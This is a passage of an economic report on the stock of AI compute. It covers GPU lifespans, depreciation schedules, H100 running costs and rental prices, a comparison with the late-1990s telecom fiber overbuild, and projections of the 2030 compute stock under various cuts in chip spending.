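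The longest records of GPU service life come from older supercomputers. The Titan supercomputer in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes 19,319 of its GPUs. The first failure was a lost connection to the computer for 1,127 of them and a memory error for 3,093, together 22% of the GPUs analyzed. Titan's successor, Summit, ran more than 27,000 of Nvidia's V100 GPUs from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke, a software engineer, found no sign that it had needed a second set. GPUs in the French supercomputer Jean Zay are busy 85% to 94% of the time for five to six years and then do lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

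Newer chips may not last as long as older ones. In one production study that *Leto* cites, H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as A100s. The H100s also had 2.4 times as much memory, so errors per gigabyte rose by only about a third. Tom's Hardware reported a claim, attributed to an unnamed Alphabet specialist, that data-center GPUs last only one to three years, but it could not verify who had made the claim. If half of all chips failed within two years, the annual failure rate would be about 29%, three times the rate from Meta's report. By contrast, Google has said that some of its TPUs are still fully used after eight years. The H100 has no long-term record yet because Nvidia only began shipping it in late 2022.

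### Depreciation schedules

Companies choose a chip's accounting life, the number of years over which they spread its cost. Amazon lengthened the accounting life of its servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). It later raised it to six, then cut it to five because AI hardware was improving so quickly. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft still used six years in June 2026, according to 李佳's *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* (2026). CoreWeave also uses six, and the neocloud Nebius moved from four to five in January (both figures from company filings, collected in Feeley's *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, 2026).

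The investor Michael Burry argues that these useful lives are too long, and estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, an analysis for investors, Cooper (2026) is not persuaded that the lives are unreasonable. Cooper sees bigger problems in the US accounting rules, which don't require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately and apply a changed estimate only to future years.

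Burry's critics often point out that old chips still work, but Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that this doesn't prove the accounting is right or the investment profitable. Depreciating a $40,000 chip over four years adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses, while depreciating the same chip over eight years adds $5,000. The choice of schedule matters for the compute stock mainly because it could affect new orders. If companies had to shorten their depreciation schedules, they would report lower profits, and their shareholders might object to the next round of purchases.

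### What an H100 costs to run

Whether a chip is worth running depends on its hourly cost, which Matsuoka splits into three parts:

*hourly cost = share of the purchase price + electricity + operations*

In symbols:

*C = P × k / (8760 × T) + W / 1000 × PUE × e + o*

*P* is the price of the chip, and *k* is a multiplier of 1.5 for the server, network and building around it. *T* is the number of years the owner takes to recover the price, here four, and each year has 8,760 hours. *W* is the chip's power draw in watts, *PUE* is the overhead for cooling and other site needs, *e* is the price of a kilowatt-hour, and *o* covers staff, network and maintenance.

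The table uses Matsuoka's values and a price of $25,000, the average Epoch AI derives from Nvidia's sales figures for the H100 and H200.

| Part | Calculation | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.7 kW × 1.3 × $0.08 | $0.07 |
| Operations | | $0.25 |
| **Running cost** | | **$0.32** |
| Share of the purchase price | $25,000 × 1.5 / (8,760 × 4) | $1.07 |
| **Full cost** | | **$1.39** |

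A buyer who also wants a 12% return needs about $1.73 an hour. All these figures assume the chip never stands idle. If customers rent it only 70% of the time, the full cost per rented hour rises from $1.39 to $1.99.

The running cost may be lower than 32 cents. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar formula but sets maintenance at 3% of the purchase price a year, or 9 cents an hour for this H100. Adding electricity brings the total to 16 cents, though the formula has no separate term for staff. Even with expensive electricity, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, Matsuoka's running cost is only 43 cents.

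Rents are now far above these costs. In mid-October 2026, an index of neocloud transactions put the price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

But H100 rents have collapsed before. Feeley cites an index that fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. The same fall from $2.74 would bring the rent to $1.18 an hour. At that rent, someone who bought a chip for $25,000 would recover only about 80% of the price over four years, before interest. An owner who had already paid for the chip would still clear 86 cents an hour, and so would have no reason to switch it off.

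Debt does not affect this decision, because a neocloud owes its lenders the same amount whether or not its chips run. It loses less by running them as long as the rent covers the running cost. For an H100, rent would have to fall 88% from its October level before it no longer covered that cost. Even then, some owners would keep their chips running for a while, because much of the 25 cents for operations goes to staff and networks that a site needs anyway, and switching off a single chip saves little more than the 7 cents of electricity.

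### Rents of older chips

The A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, went on sale in 2020, so it is a good test of a chip's economic life. Ornn, a company that tracks compute prices, found in its September 2026 paper *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that customers were renting 90% of the A100 capacity that cloud providers offered on demand, up from 74% in March. Providers were also offering 13% more A100 capacity, so the amount rented grew by about 37%, while the price rose 20%.

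Ornn also estimates prices for long contracts. Its five-year price for an A100 is 80% of the one-month price, compared with 60% for an H100 and 54% for Nvidia's newer B200. By the end of such a contract, the A100 design would be more than 11 years old. Nobody has to honor these estimates, so the occupancy figures are stronger evidence.

A year earlier, rents seemed to support the opposite view. CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from a Princeton research center, argued that strong demand for old chips would let cloud companies charge enough to justify what they had paid for them, but that the available prices suggested they couldn't. Rents have since risen sharply. The H100's rent went from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September, as companies that couldn't get newer chips turned to older ones (정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*), and it was still rising in late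 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). But these prices reflect a shortage, so they are a poor guide to what an old chip would earn in a glut.

Old chips are also less suited to running large models. Matsuoka calculates that a large open model such as GLM-5.2 needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, which takes ten of Nvidia's H100s or three of its newer GB300s. Splitting a model across ten chips increases the traffic between them and slows its output. Old chips are much better suited to smaller models. On one such model, Ornn found that a fully used A100 produced a million tokens for 12 cents, compared with 27 cents on an H100, although the two measurements came from different setups.

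Whether it pays to run a still older chip depends on the local price of electricity. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo et al., 2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s that ran language models for a year. By March 2026, a V100 that had cost $10,000 in 2018 sold for $60 in bulk, and the cluster would have cost about $22,000, compared with $600,000 for a new server with eight B200s. But the old chips used so much more electricity per token that the cluster paid off only where power was cheap.

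### When a newer chip deserves the power

An owner may remove a profitable chip if a newer one would earn more in its place. This happens when a site has no spare electricity, so that every new chip needs the power connection of an old one. Matsuoka writes the condition for replacement as:

*b(new) × (p − full cost of new) > b(old) × (p − running cost of old)*

Here *p* is the market price for each petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data that a chip reads from its memory, and both costs are also per petabyte. The factor *b* is the chip's memory bandwidth per watt, so each side of the condition is the profit from one watt. Only the new chip has to recover its purchase price, but it does more work per watt than the old one.

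An H100 reads about 6 petabytes an hour from memory in practice, so its running cost of 32 cents an hour comes to 5.4 cents per petabyte. Nvidia's Rubin chips deliver 2.2 times as much bandwidth per watt as the H100. Matsuoka expects a Rubin chip to cost $58,000 in 2028 if memory prices return to normal, which would make its full cost about 8.4 cents per petabyte. On these figures, replacing an H100 pays once the market price is above roughly 11 cents per petabyte.

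| Price per petabyte | Same price as H100 rent per hour | Hourly profit per kilowatt, old H100 | Hourly profit per kilowatt, new Rubin | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $1.21 | $1.26 | $2.22 | Replace the H100 |
| 11 cents | $0.66 | $0.49 | $0.49 | Either |
| 9 cents | $0.54 | $0.31 | $0.11 | Keep the H100 |
| 5 cents | $0.30 | −$0.03 | −$0.66 | Switch it off and buy nothing |

At October's rents, the condition clearly favors replacement wherever power is the limit. Yet in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. This is probably because buyers couldn't get enough new chips. An owner should prefer a Rubin to an H100 when both are available, but while the owner waits for a Rubin, the only alternative to the H100 is an empty rack.

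In calmer markets, owners have replaced chips sooner. Cao and colleagues put the typical time from delivery to removal at around three years, in line with warranties. Large numbers of V100s have reached the second-hand market this way, most of them still working. Removing them reduced the first owner's capacity, but those that were resold stayed in the world's stock.

### Two opposite effects of a downturn

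Low rents push the oldest chips out of service. By 2029, many owners will have paid off their B200s, which by Matsuoka's figures cost only 2.2 cents per petabyte to run. If competition among those owners drove the price down to 4 cents per petabyte, a B200 would earn 63 cents an hour and cost 35 cents to run. An H100 would earn 24 cents an hour but cost 32 cents to run, so its owner would switch it off or sell it to someone with cheaper electricity.

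A downturn also keeps other chips in service longer, because fewer new chips need their power connections. In the table above, when the price falls from 20 cents to 9, the best choice changes from replacing the H100 to keeping it. If a company cancels the Rubins meant for a site, or has spare power because a tenant left, no other chip needs the H100's power, so the H100 is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

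High chip prices have the same effect. If memory stays scarce until 2030, Matsuoka expects a Rubin to cost $78,000 in 2028, which would raise the price at which replacement pays for itself from 11 cents to about 15 cents.

In a moderate downturn, the second effect, keeping chips in service longer, is probably larger. For an H100, it applies at rents between about 32 and 66 cents an hour, far below today's. The chips most at risk from low rents, those sold before 2024, come to around 2 million H100e, or about 4% of everything sold by the end of 2026. Most of the rest are less than three years old. Keeping those newer chips for an extra year would preserve far more capacity than scrapping all the older ones would remove. A very deep slump could reverse this by pushing H100 rents below 32 cents while millions of paid-off B200s sat idle.

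### When the owner fails

When an owner goes bankrupt, lenders have the first claim on any chips that secured their loans. According to McNulty, when xAI borrowed $5 billion in June 2025, its lenders got the right to take over Colossus, the company's 200,000-GPU cluster in Memphis, and rent it out until they recovered their money.

Such lenders would want the chips to stay in use. Feeley gives the example of a $1 billion cluster with $700 million of debt. If its resale value fell as fast as H100 rents did between 2023 and 2025, it would be worth about $430 million after two years. Selling it immediately would leave the lenders with a large loss, while renting it out might recover more. McNulty doubts that renting it out would be easy, because a cluster needs constant repair by people who know it well, and they may leave when the owner fails. Chips could then stand idle for months even if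 customers wanted them.

xAI has since found a tenant without any default. It leased all of the first Colossus site to Anthropic, which Matsuoka reads as a sign that xAI didn't need the capacity itself. The chips stayed where they were, and a different company put them to work.

A struggling neocloud could also sell its whole business. Experts interviewed in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expect a failed neocloud's assets to be sold or to change control at a new price, with little disruption for its customers. Feeley thinks buyers would mainly want the sites. A typical US power project completed in 2025 had taken 61 months from its grid connection request to the start of operation, while Nvidia makes more GPUs every quarter. Such a buyer might later replace the old chips with newer ones, but only if the replacement condition held.

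#### Cryptocurrency miners after 2022

Cryptocurrency mining went through a similar crash. Miners earn coins by running specialized computers around the clock, and many had borrowed to buy them during the boom of 2021. Bitcoin lost almost two-thirds of its value in 2022. The three cases below ended in different ways, but in each of them the machines survived:

- Stronghold Digital Mining handed about 26,000 machines to its lender, NYDIG, in exchange for the cancellation of $67 million of debt.
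- Argo Blockchain sold its large Texas site to Galaxy Digital for $65 million and kept its machines there as a tenant.
- Core Scientific filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, went on mining throughout, and left bankruptcy in January 2024.

Despite these failures, the Bitcoin network's total computing power grew by about 40% during 2022, because machines ordered in the boom kept arriving. Miners have continued to fail since. Poolin entered bankruptcy in July 2026 with more than $173 million in liabilities and a plan to sell its assets, according to Law360's *Crypto Miner Poolin Hits Ch. 11 After China Ban, Market Slump*.

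Electricity makes up most of a Bitcoin miner's costs, so a fall in price makes old mining machines unprofitable much sooner than it would an H100. But miners don't need customers, because the network rewards whatever computing power is running, while an AI chip earns nothing unless somebody wants its output. In an AI slump, chips would therefore be less likely than mining machines to become too expensive to run, but more likely to stand idle for lack of work.

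### Installed and utilized compute

The amount of compute doing work depends on both the stock and its utilization:

*utilized compute = installed stock × utilization*

Suppose the world has 100 million H100e installed and 90% of it is in use. If demand drops and utilization falls to 60%, the compute in use shrinks by a third within weeks, from 90 million to 60 million H100e. The installed stock is still 100 million, and it would grow over the following months as chips already on order arrived.

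When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, Chinese miners had to switch off their machines, and the computing power running on the network fell by about half between May and July. Most of the machines were intact, and the miners shipped many of them to the United States, Kazakhstan and other countries. By December, the network's computing power had returned to its earlier level.

Analysts can't observe the utilization of AI chips directly. Ornn's occupancy figure is the share of capacity on offer that customers have rented, and it excludes chips that companies use themselves. Rented chips can also sit idle. theCUBE Research's *The AI Bubble Won't Burst Because AI Fails* points out that a GPU may stand by while an AI agent waits for a database or another program. If customers rent 90% of a cluster and keep the rented chips busy 65% of the time, only about 59% of the cluster's capacity is doing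 work. Under take-or-pay contracts, which charge customers whether or not they use the chips, work could fall well before rents or occupancy did.

Companies can put idle chips back into use much faster than they can build new data centers, so the amount of compute in use could recover quickly after a short slump. Idle chips also delay new orders. If utilization has fallen to 60% and owners want it back at 90% before they expand, demand must first grow by 50%. At 20% growth a year, that takes more than two years, during which the installed stock might hardly grow.

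## The telecom fiber overbuild: how far the comparison holds

In the late 1990s, US telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers needed, largely to carry Internet traffic. Many of them then went bankrupt, and the industry spent years after 2000 working off idle capacity. People who expect an AI crash often cite this episode. Investment fell by half, but the fiber stayed in the ground and traffic kept growing almost as fast as before, so the collapse was less general than popular accounts tend to suggest. The fiber corresponds to the stock of AI compute, but chips wear out sooner and cost more, and more of their capacity is used from the start.

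### Investment, fiber and traffic

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the boom to 1997, after new technology and regulation had transformed the industry. Capex rose from $55.3 billion in 1996 to $118.1 billion in 2000, then fell 52% to $57.0 billion in 2003, according to USTelecom, an industry association. Fiber accounted for only part of this. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) puts fiber spending at over $100 billion from 1998 to 2000, when total capex was $282 billion.

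The table combines the economist Christiaan Hogendorn's count of the routes that companies owned in the national long-distance networks, from *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (2004), with the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's traffic estimates, from *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World*. A route mile is a mile of cable path, however many strands of glass the cable contains.

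| Year | Telecom capex | Route miles owned by national networks | US Internet backbone traffic in December, terabytes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $55.3 billion | 101,000 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | $65.3 billion | 115,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | $72.1 billion | 140,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | $91.8 billion | 175,000 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | $118.1 billion | 200,000 | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | $111.5 billion | 211,000 | 40,000–70,000 |
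| 2002 | $72.0 billion | No count | 80,000–140,000 |
| 2003 | $57.0 billion | No count | 140,000–250,000 |

Traffic grew about sevenfold in the three years when capex halved. Telecom companies also kept their customers. Their US revenue rose 3% in 2001 and fell only 2.7% in 2002, when they cut capex by 35%.

Even in 2003 the industry invested slightly more than in 1996, so it kept adding equipment throughout the bust. But capex recovered slowly, reaching $70.1 billion in 2006. USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) gives a figure of $89.6 billion, still below the 2000 peak even without adjusting for inflation.

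Hogendorn's count ends in 2001, but bankrupt companies had no reason to dig up their cables. Buried ducts have no other use, so creditors did better by selling or running the networks. Owners did, however, retire some old undersea cables. In 2002 they shut down TAT-8, the first transatlantic fiber cable, because a single channel on the newest cables carried about 18 times as much as all of TAT-8.

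### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Many investors greatly overestimated how fast demand was growing. In April 1998, a US Department of Commerce report repeated an estimate, attributed to the network company UUNET, that Internet traffic doubled every 100 days, which is nearly 13-fold growth a year. Traffic had briefly grown almost that fast. Galbi's *Growth in the "New Economy"* cites a careful study that found backbone traffic grew about 1,000% a year in 1995 and 1996, then 100% a year in 1997 and 1998.

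In an email to network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about capacity rather than traffic, and only about their own network. Others applied the figure to the whole Internet and kept using it for years. In late 2000, James Crowe, head of the fiber company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fiber could not keep up.

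Odlyzko pointed out in *Internet growth* that simple arithmetic would have exposed the error. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold a year, or almost 17 million-fold from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. At that rate, each of the world's 500 million Internet users would have had to receive about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock, but most had modems that could carry no more than 28,000.

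Some investors also thought new capacity would create its own demand. Odlyzko tested this with data from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, which tripled the capacity of its extremely congested link to the United States in December 1998. Traffic grew a little faster for a short time, then returned to its usual growth of 88% a year.

By the end of November 2000, SWITCH had raised the link's capacity from 8 to 310 megabits per second, a 39-fold increase in two years. Traffic grew 88% a year, or only 3.5-fold over the same period. If the link was full at the start, it was about 9% full two years later. This is one academic link, but it shows how fast a real bandwidth shortage could end.

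### How better equipment enlarged the glut

Equipment at each end of a fiber strand turns data into laser light and back. In the 1990s, engineers learned to send many colors of light through one strand at once, each carrying a separate channel. A company could therefore multiply the capacity of a strand it had buried years earlier by installing new equipment at each end.

Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* estimates that the potential capacity of US long-distance networks grew about 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while demand grew about fourfold. Capacity grew this much because companies increased the total length of fiber strands about fivefold and better equipment increased what each strand could carry about 100-fold.

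Demand grew so little because Internet traffic, the fast-growing part, was still a small share of the total. Odlyzko's figures for 1997 show how the fourfold increase comes about:

| Use | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Phone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
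| Total | 100% | | 399 |

If supply and demand were in balance in 1997, a fivefold increase in fiber alone would have left only a slight excess by 2001. Almost all of the glut came from the equipment. Anyone who believed traffic was growing 13-fold a year would still have expected a shortage, since that rate compounds to about 25,000-fold in four years.

Companies laid many strands they didn't need yet because extra strands were cheap. Most of the money went to rights of way and digging, according to an article in the optics magazine Laser Focus World. A company already digging a trench could put in a cable with up to 432 strands and avoid digging again. It could then buy the expensive equipment as traffic grew.

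The most quoted figures on unused fiber are misleading because they count capacity on which companies had spent little. The research firm TeleGeography estimated that about 10% of strands carried traffic and that companies had activated about 10% of the possible channels on those strands, so only about 1% of potential capacity was in service. The unused 99% was mostly cheap glass, plus channels for which nobody had bought equipment.

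A better measure of wasted investment is how much of the fully equipped capacity was in use. Shing Yin, an analyst at the consulting firm RHK, estimated that Internet traffic used only 5% to 15% of that capacity. Some of the spare capacity was intentional, since networks need backup lines and room for traffic peaks. Around 40 companies also ran Internet backbones side by side. In mid-2002, traffic on the busiest Internet route, from New York to Washington, would have used less than a fifth of the capacity of one modern fiber strand.

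### Supplier loans and bankruptcies

Telecom companies had borrowed heavily to build their networks. In 2002, Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, cited estimates that they owed nearly $1 trillion, more than three times the industry's annual US revenue.

Telecom companies got some of their money from their equipment suppliers. Lucent, the largest North American equipment maker, had $7.2 billion of customer-financing commitments in March 2000, or about 19% of its sales in the previous fiscal year, according to CFO. Its Canadian rival Nortel had $4.1 billion at the end of that year. By comparison, the rent that Nvidia has guaranteed for OpenAI's Ohio campus equals about 23% of Nvidia's annualized revenue, though any payments would be spread over many years.

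The equipment was poor security for these loans. Nortel gave the phone company NETtel $150 million of credit in 2000. NETtel went bankrupt that October, and the highest bid for its assets was $21.4 million, or 14% of the credit (eWeek, *Vendor Financing Backfires*). In April 2001 Winstar, a Lucent customer, missed about $75 million of interest payments, filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion, accusing it of breaking a supply agreement (Gregson, 2001, *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing*).

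Suppliers then cut back their lending, just as their customers were losing access to other funding. Lucent reduced its customer financing from $5.3 billion to $1.3 billion within about a year, according to GlobalCapital's *Vendors Escaping Bludgeoned Leap Paper*. Nortel lost $19.6 billion in a single quarter of 2001, CNNMoney (2001) reported. Lucent's annual revenue fell 69% between 1999 and 2002, according to the investor Tunguz, partly because it had spun off businesses.

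Of the 19 national networks that Hogendorn lists in 2001, WorldCom, Global Crossing, Williams, XO and several others failed, but AT&T, Sprint, Qwest and Level 3 avoided bankruptcy. Those four owned 46% of the route miles, so Hogendorn's statement that almost all of the networks were bankrupt in 2002 is too strong.

Many of the failed companies had built little themselves. They rented strands or duct space from competitors, or swapped access with them, and advertised the combined routes as their own. From 1996 to 2001, advertised networks grew by about 292,000 route miles, but companies built only about 110,000. When EPIK, one of the failed companies, ran into trouble in 2001, its network shrank from 11,500 route miles to 1,244, but the fiber it gave up belonged to other companies and stayed in place.

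Hogendorn concludes that companies built a reasonable number of routes and that the sharing caused the ruinous competition. His evidence concerns the number of competitors, not how much of the fiber was in use, so his conclusion is compatible with the very low usage that TeleGeography and Yin found.

### New owners and lower prices

New owners and reorganized companies kept the large networks running. WorldCom shed most of its debt, renamed itself MCI and became part of Verizon in 2006. Singapore Technologies Telemedia took control of Global Crossing for $250 million. Level 3 bought the networks of two failed competitors, Genuity in 2003 and WilTel (Williams's successor) in 2005.

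The bankruptcy of 360networks shows how such sales pushed prices down. The company had spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable that sold for $18 million, about 2% of its cost. Running the cable cost $10 million a year. A 12% return on the original price would have taken another $102 million, so the first owner needed about $112 million a year in revenue. The new owner needed only about $12 million for the same return, so it could make money at prices that would have bankrupted anyone who had paid full price for a cable.

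Odlyzko estimated that by about 2004, long-distance Internet capacity cost $100 a month per megabit per second, or about $2 a month for a typical broadband customer. Cheap capacity helped users and the companies that served them, but gave nobody a reason to build new long-distance routes.

### How long the glut lasted

The spare capacity on working equipment probably lasted only a few years. Yin estimated that traffic grew 85% in 2002. If traffic was at 10% of the equipment's capacity at the end of that year and kept growing at the same rate, it would have reached 40% in a little over two years. At that level, it makes sense for the operator of a busy network with backup lines to order more equipment.

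The unused fiber lasted much longer. If 1% of the fiber's potential capacity was in service, demand had to grow 100-fold to use all of it. That would take seven and a half years at 85% annual growth, until 2010, or more than 11 years at 50%, until 2014. Further improvements in equipment would have pushed those dates back. In December 2001, some analysts still expected a much quicker recovery. The research firm TeleChoice forecast that unused fiber between the largest US cities could run out as early as 2004 (Channel Futures, 2001). *Internet economics, Internet evolution, and misleading networking myths* (Odlyzko, 2005) still described an industry suffering from gross overinvestment.

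AI has now helped revive fiber construction. *Zayo locks in fiber supply as AI infrastructure demand intensifies* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the fiber company Zayo plans to build 15,000 new route miles by 2030, more than 8,000 of them on long-distance routes developed with Nvidia. Companies built about 25,000 route miles of national networks in 2000 alone.

### Testing the comparison

The table's last column shows how each difference would affect the AI compute stock in a downturn, compared with what happened to fiber.

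| | Fiber around 2000 | AI in late 2026 | Effect on the AI compute stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset life | Decades | Six years or more for most chips | Lower, mostly after 2030 |
| Running cost as a share of full cost, including a 12% return | About 9% for the 360networks cable | About 18% for an H100 | Slightly lower in a deep slump |
| Idle capacity at the peak | At least 80% of strands unused | 90% of on-demand A100 capacity rented | Higher |
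| Buyers' other income | Large for AT&T, small for newcomers | Large for hyperscalers, small for neoclouds | Higher, if hyperscalers keep spending |
| Evidence of demand | A claim about one company's network | Revenue, rents and token counts | Higher |
| Debt | Nearly $1 trillion owed | About $600 billion raised in 11 months | Higher for hyperscalers, similar for neoclouds |
| Technical progress | Multiplied the capacity of old strands | Comes mostly with new chips | Higher |

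Asset life would matter most in a long slump. Nearly all telecom fiber would still have worked after ten years without investment, whereas most of the AI compute stock would be gone after ten years without new chips. The effect by 2030 is much smaller because so many of today's chips are less than three years old.

Running costs matter only once rents have fallen a long way. They make up a smaller share of a cable's full cost than of a chip's, so rents can fall further before a cable's owner switches it off.

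The comparison of buyers' income offers limited reassurance, because companies can cut investment even when their revenue holds up. Telecom revenue hardly fell in 2002, yet the industry cut its capex by more than a third. Part of the cut came from newcomers that could no longer borrow, but companies with millions of paying customers also cut back because they had all the long-distance capacity they needed. Microsoft or Google could likewise decide they have enough chips and buy fewer while remaining very profitable.

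On average, AI companies are financially stronger borrowers than the telecom newcomers were. The hyperscalers hold more cash than debt, but neoclouds look much more like Winstar, one of those newcomers. AI debt raised in 2026 equals perhaps 60% of the year's capex, but some of it pays for later years or replaces older loans, so the share of chips bought on credit is probably lower.

Demand is easier to check today because AI companies report revenue and several firms track chip rental prices. Token counts exaggerate the growth in demand, but by less than the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which implied 13-fold annual growth when traffic was only doubling each year. Some AI revenue, though, comes from developers spending investors' money, much as some telecom companies' sales depended on newcomers spending borrowed money.

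Technical progress is probably the biggest difference between the two cases. New equipment made an old fiber strand about 100 times as useful in four years. An installed chip can improve only through better software. If software cuts the hardware needed per token by 30% a year, as Matsuoka assumes, the chip can process about four times as many tokens after four years. Telecom companies could therefore meet fast-growing demand for years with the fiber they had, but AI companies need new chips to do so. Newer chips also offer more computing power per dollar, which would offset part of a spending cut as deep as the one in telecom.

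### Whether AI will repeat the pattern

People who expect AI to repeat the pattern can accept that the demand is real. Internet traffic roughly doubled every year, and the industry still crashed because it had built for much faster growth. The forecast of 600 million H100e by mid-2030 requires the compute stock to double every year, and demand that grew by half each year would fall far behind. Today's shortage is weak evidence against a later glut, since the SWITCH link went from congested to nearly empty in two years.

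Investors can also be right about a technology and still lose money on it. The largest technology and telecom companies of the 1990s boom, including Microsoft, Cisco, Intel and Lucent, together returned minus 60% over the following ten years (*Why the bursting of the AI bubble would be a much more*, The Globe and Mail). Losses like that would make it much harder for AI companies to sell shares to pay for chips. The telecom companies now investing in AI infrastructure may face a similar wait for returns, since the research firm Omdia expects their revenue to trail capacity growth for years (Kendall, 2026, *Building the AI backbone, waiting on the AI billions*).

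The argument against the comparison is that the fiber excess arose in a way that an excess of AI chips would not. Telecom companies buried spare strands because glass was cheap, and most of those strands had no customers even at the height of the boom. A $25,000 chip is too expensive to buy as a spare just because the data center is already open. So much fiber capacity was available that SWITCH could expand its link 39-fold in two years, while the stock of AI compute grows about 2.6-fold a year, or almost sevenfold in two. If demand for AI compute disappoints, rents will fall while much of the planned capacity is still unbuilt, and chip owners can cancel orders.

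Chips already on order would still arrive, so this warning may come too late to prevent a glut, but it should prevent one as large as the fiber glut. A fall in AI capex as large as the telecom one is easier to imagine, because large buyers would only have to decide that they have enough chips for a few years.

Fiber is a poor guide to how soon chip orders would recover, because better equipment removed most of the need for new cable. Railroads are a closer comparison, because carrying much more freight eventually requires more track. After the British railway crash of the late 1840s, traffic and revenue grew about tenfold between 1850 and 1900, according to Odlyzko, and the network tripled in length. Growing demand for AI would likewise bring chip orders back, but we can't tell from 50 years of railroad history whether that would happen before 2030.

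The closest thing to unused fiber in an AI slump would be finished data centers without chips. They would add nothing to the compute stock, but they would contain the parts that take longest to build, including the power connection. *Fiber becomes AI's next bottleneck* (Tomás, 2026) cites a forecast that reliable power will be the main limit on AI infrastructure for the next three to five years. Just as a telecom company could bring an unused strand into service by buying equipment for its ends, the owner of an empty data center could order chips once demand returned and have them running long before anyone could finish a new site.

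## The 2030 stock under different spending cuts

If companies halved their spending on AI chips at the start of 2027 and never raised it again, the stock of AI compute would still nearly triple by the end of 2030, but it would be about 80% smaller than if the buildout had continued. The paths below are this report's illustrations, not predictions. They use round figures so that readers can check the calculations.

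### Starting figures and baseline

Every path starts from a stock of 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, of which companies bought 30 million in 2026 and 20 million in earlier years. At Epoch AI's latest growth rate, 2026 purchases would be 33 million. Using that figure would raise every result by about 10%, which is too little to change the conclusions.

The paths assume that a dollar buys 25% more compute each year, which is slightly cautious. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, performance per dollar has grown 32% a year since the early 2010s, doubling about every 2.5 years. Matsuoka expects the cost of a given amount of compute to fall 25% a year if memory prices return to normal, so that a dollar buys 33% more each year. If the memory shortage lasts until 2030, the cost falls only 10% a year and a dollar buys 11% more.

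Additions in any later year then follow from one formula:

*additions = 30 million × s × gⁿ*

Here *s* is chip spending as a share of its 2026 level, *g* is the yearly improvement in price-performance (1.25), and *n* is the number of years after 2026. Because *s* is a share, the formula doesn't require knowing how many dollars companies spent in 2026.

The baseline without a downturn assumes that additions keep growing, but more slowly each year.

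| Year | Growth in additions | Additions (million H100e) | Growth in chip spending this requires | Stock at year-end before retirements (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | | 30 | | 50 |
| 2027 | 2.2× | 66 | 76% | 116 |
| 2028 | 1.9× | 125 | 52% | 241 |
| 2029 | 1.6× | 201 | 28% | 442 |
| 2030 | 1.4× | 281 | 12% | 723 |

This baseline reaches about 580 million H100e in mid-2030, close to the 600 million that Epoch AI forecast in 2025 but far below the 2 billion implied by the recent trend. Companies would still have to spend 3.8 times as much on chips in 2030 as in 2026.

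### How much each cut costs

Suppose chip spending halves in January 2027 and stays at that level. Companies then add 18.8 million H100e in 2027 (30 × 0.5 × 1.25), 23.4 million in 2028, 29.3 million in 2029 and 36.6 million in 2030, for a total of 108 million. They add more compute in 2030 than they did in 2026, even though they spend half as much.

The table shows the 2030 stock under each spending path. The third column subtracts all 20 million H100e sold through 2025, which assumes that every chip lasts exactly five years. Many of those chips would probably still be running in 2030, so the figures in that column are probably too low.

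| Chip spending from 2027 | Stock at end of 2030 before retirements (million H100e) | After retirements (million H100e) | Compared with end of 2026 | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as in the baseline | 723 | 703 | 14× | |
| Stays at its 2026 level | 266 | 246 | 4.9× | 65% lower |
| Halves | 158 | 138 | 2.8× | 80% lower |
| Falls 80% | 93 | 73 | 1.5× | 90% lower |

Even if companies cut spending by 80% for four years, the stock at the end of 2030 is almost 50% larger than at the start. They would have to cut spending by more than 90% to leave the stock below 50 million. Epoch AI similarly wrote in May 2026 that the compute stock could keep growing for years with flat capex, though it did not publish a projected path for the stock.

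If spending halves, most of the loss against the baseline comes from the lack of spending growth. Flat spending alone would leave the 2030 stock 457 million H100e below the baseline, a reduction of almost two-thirds. Halving spending would remove another 108 million, for a total loss of 565 million.

The kinds of downturn described earlier would land in different places:

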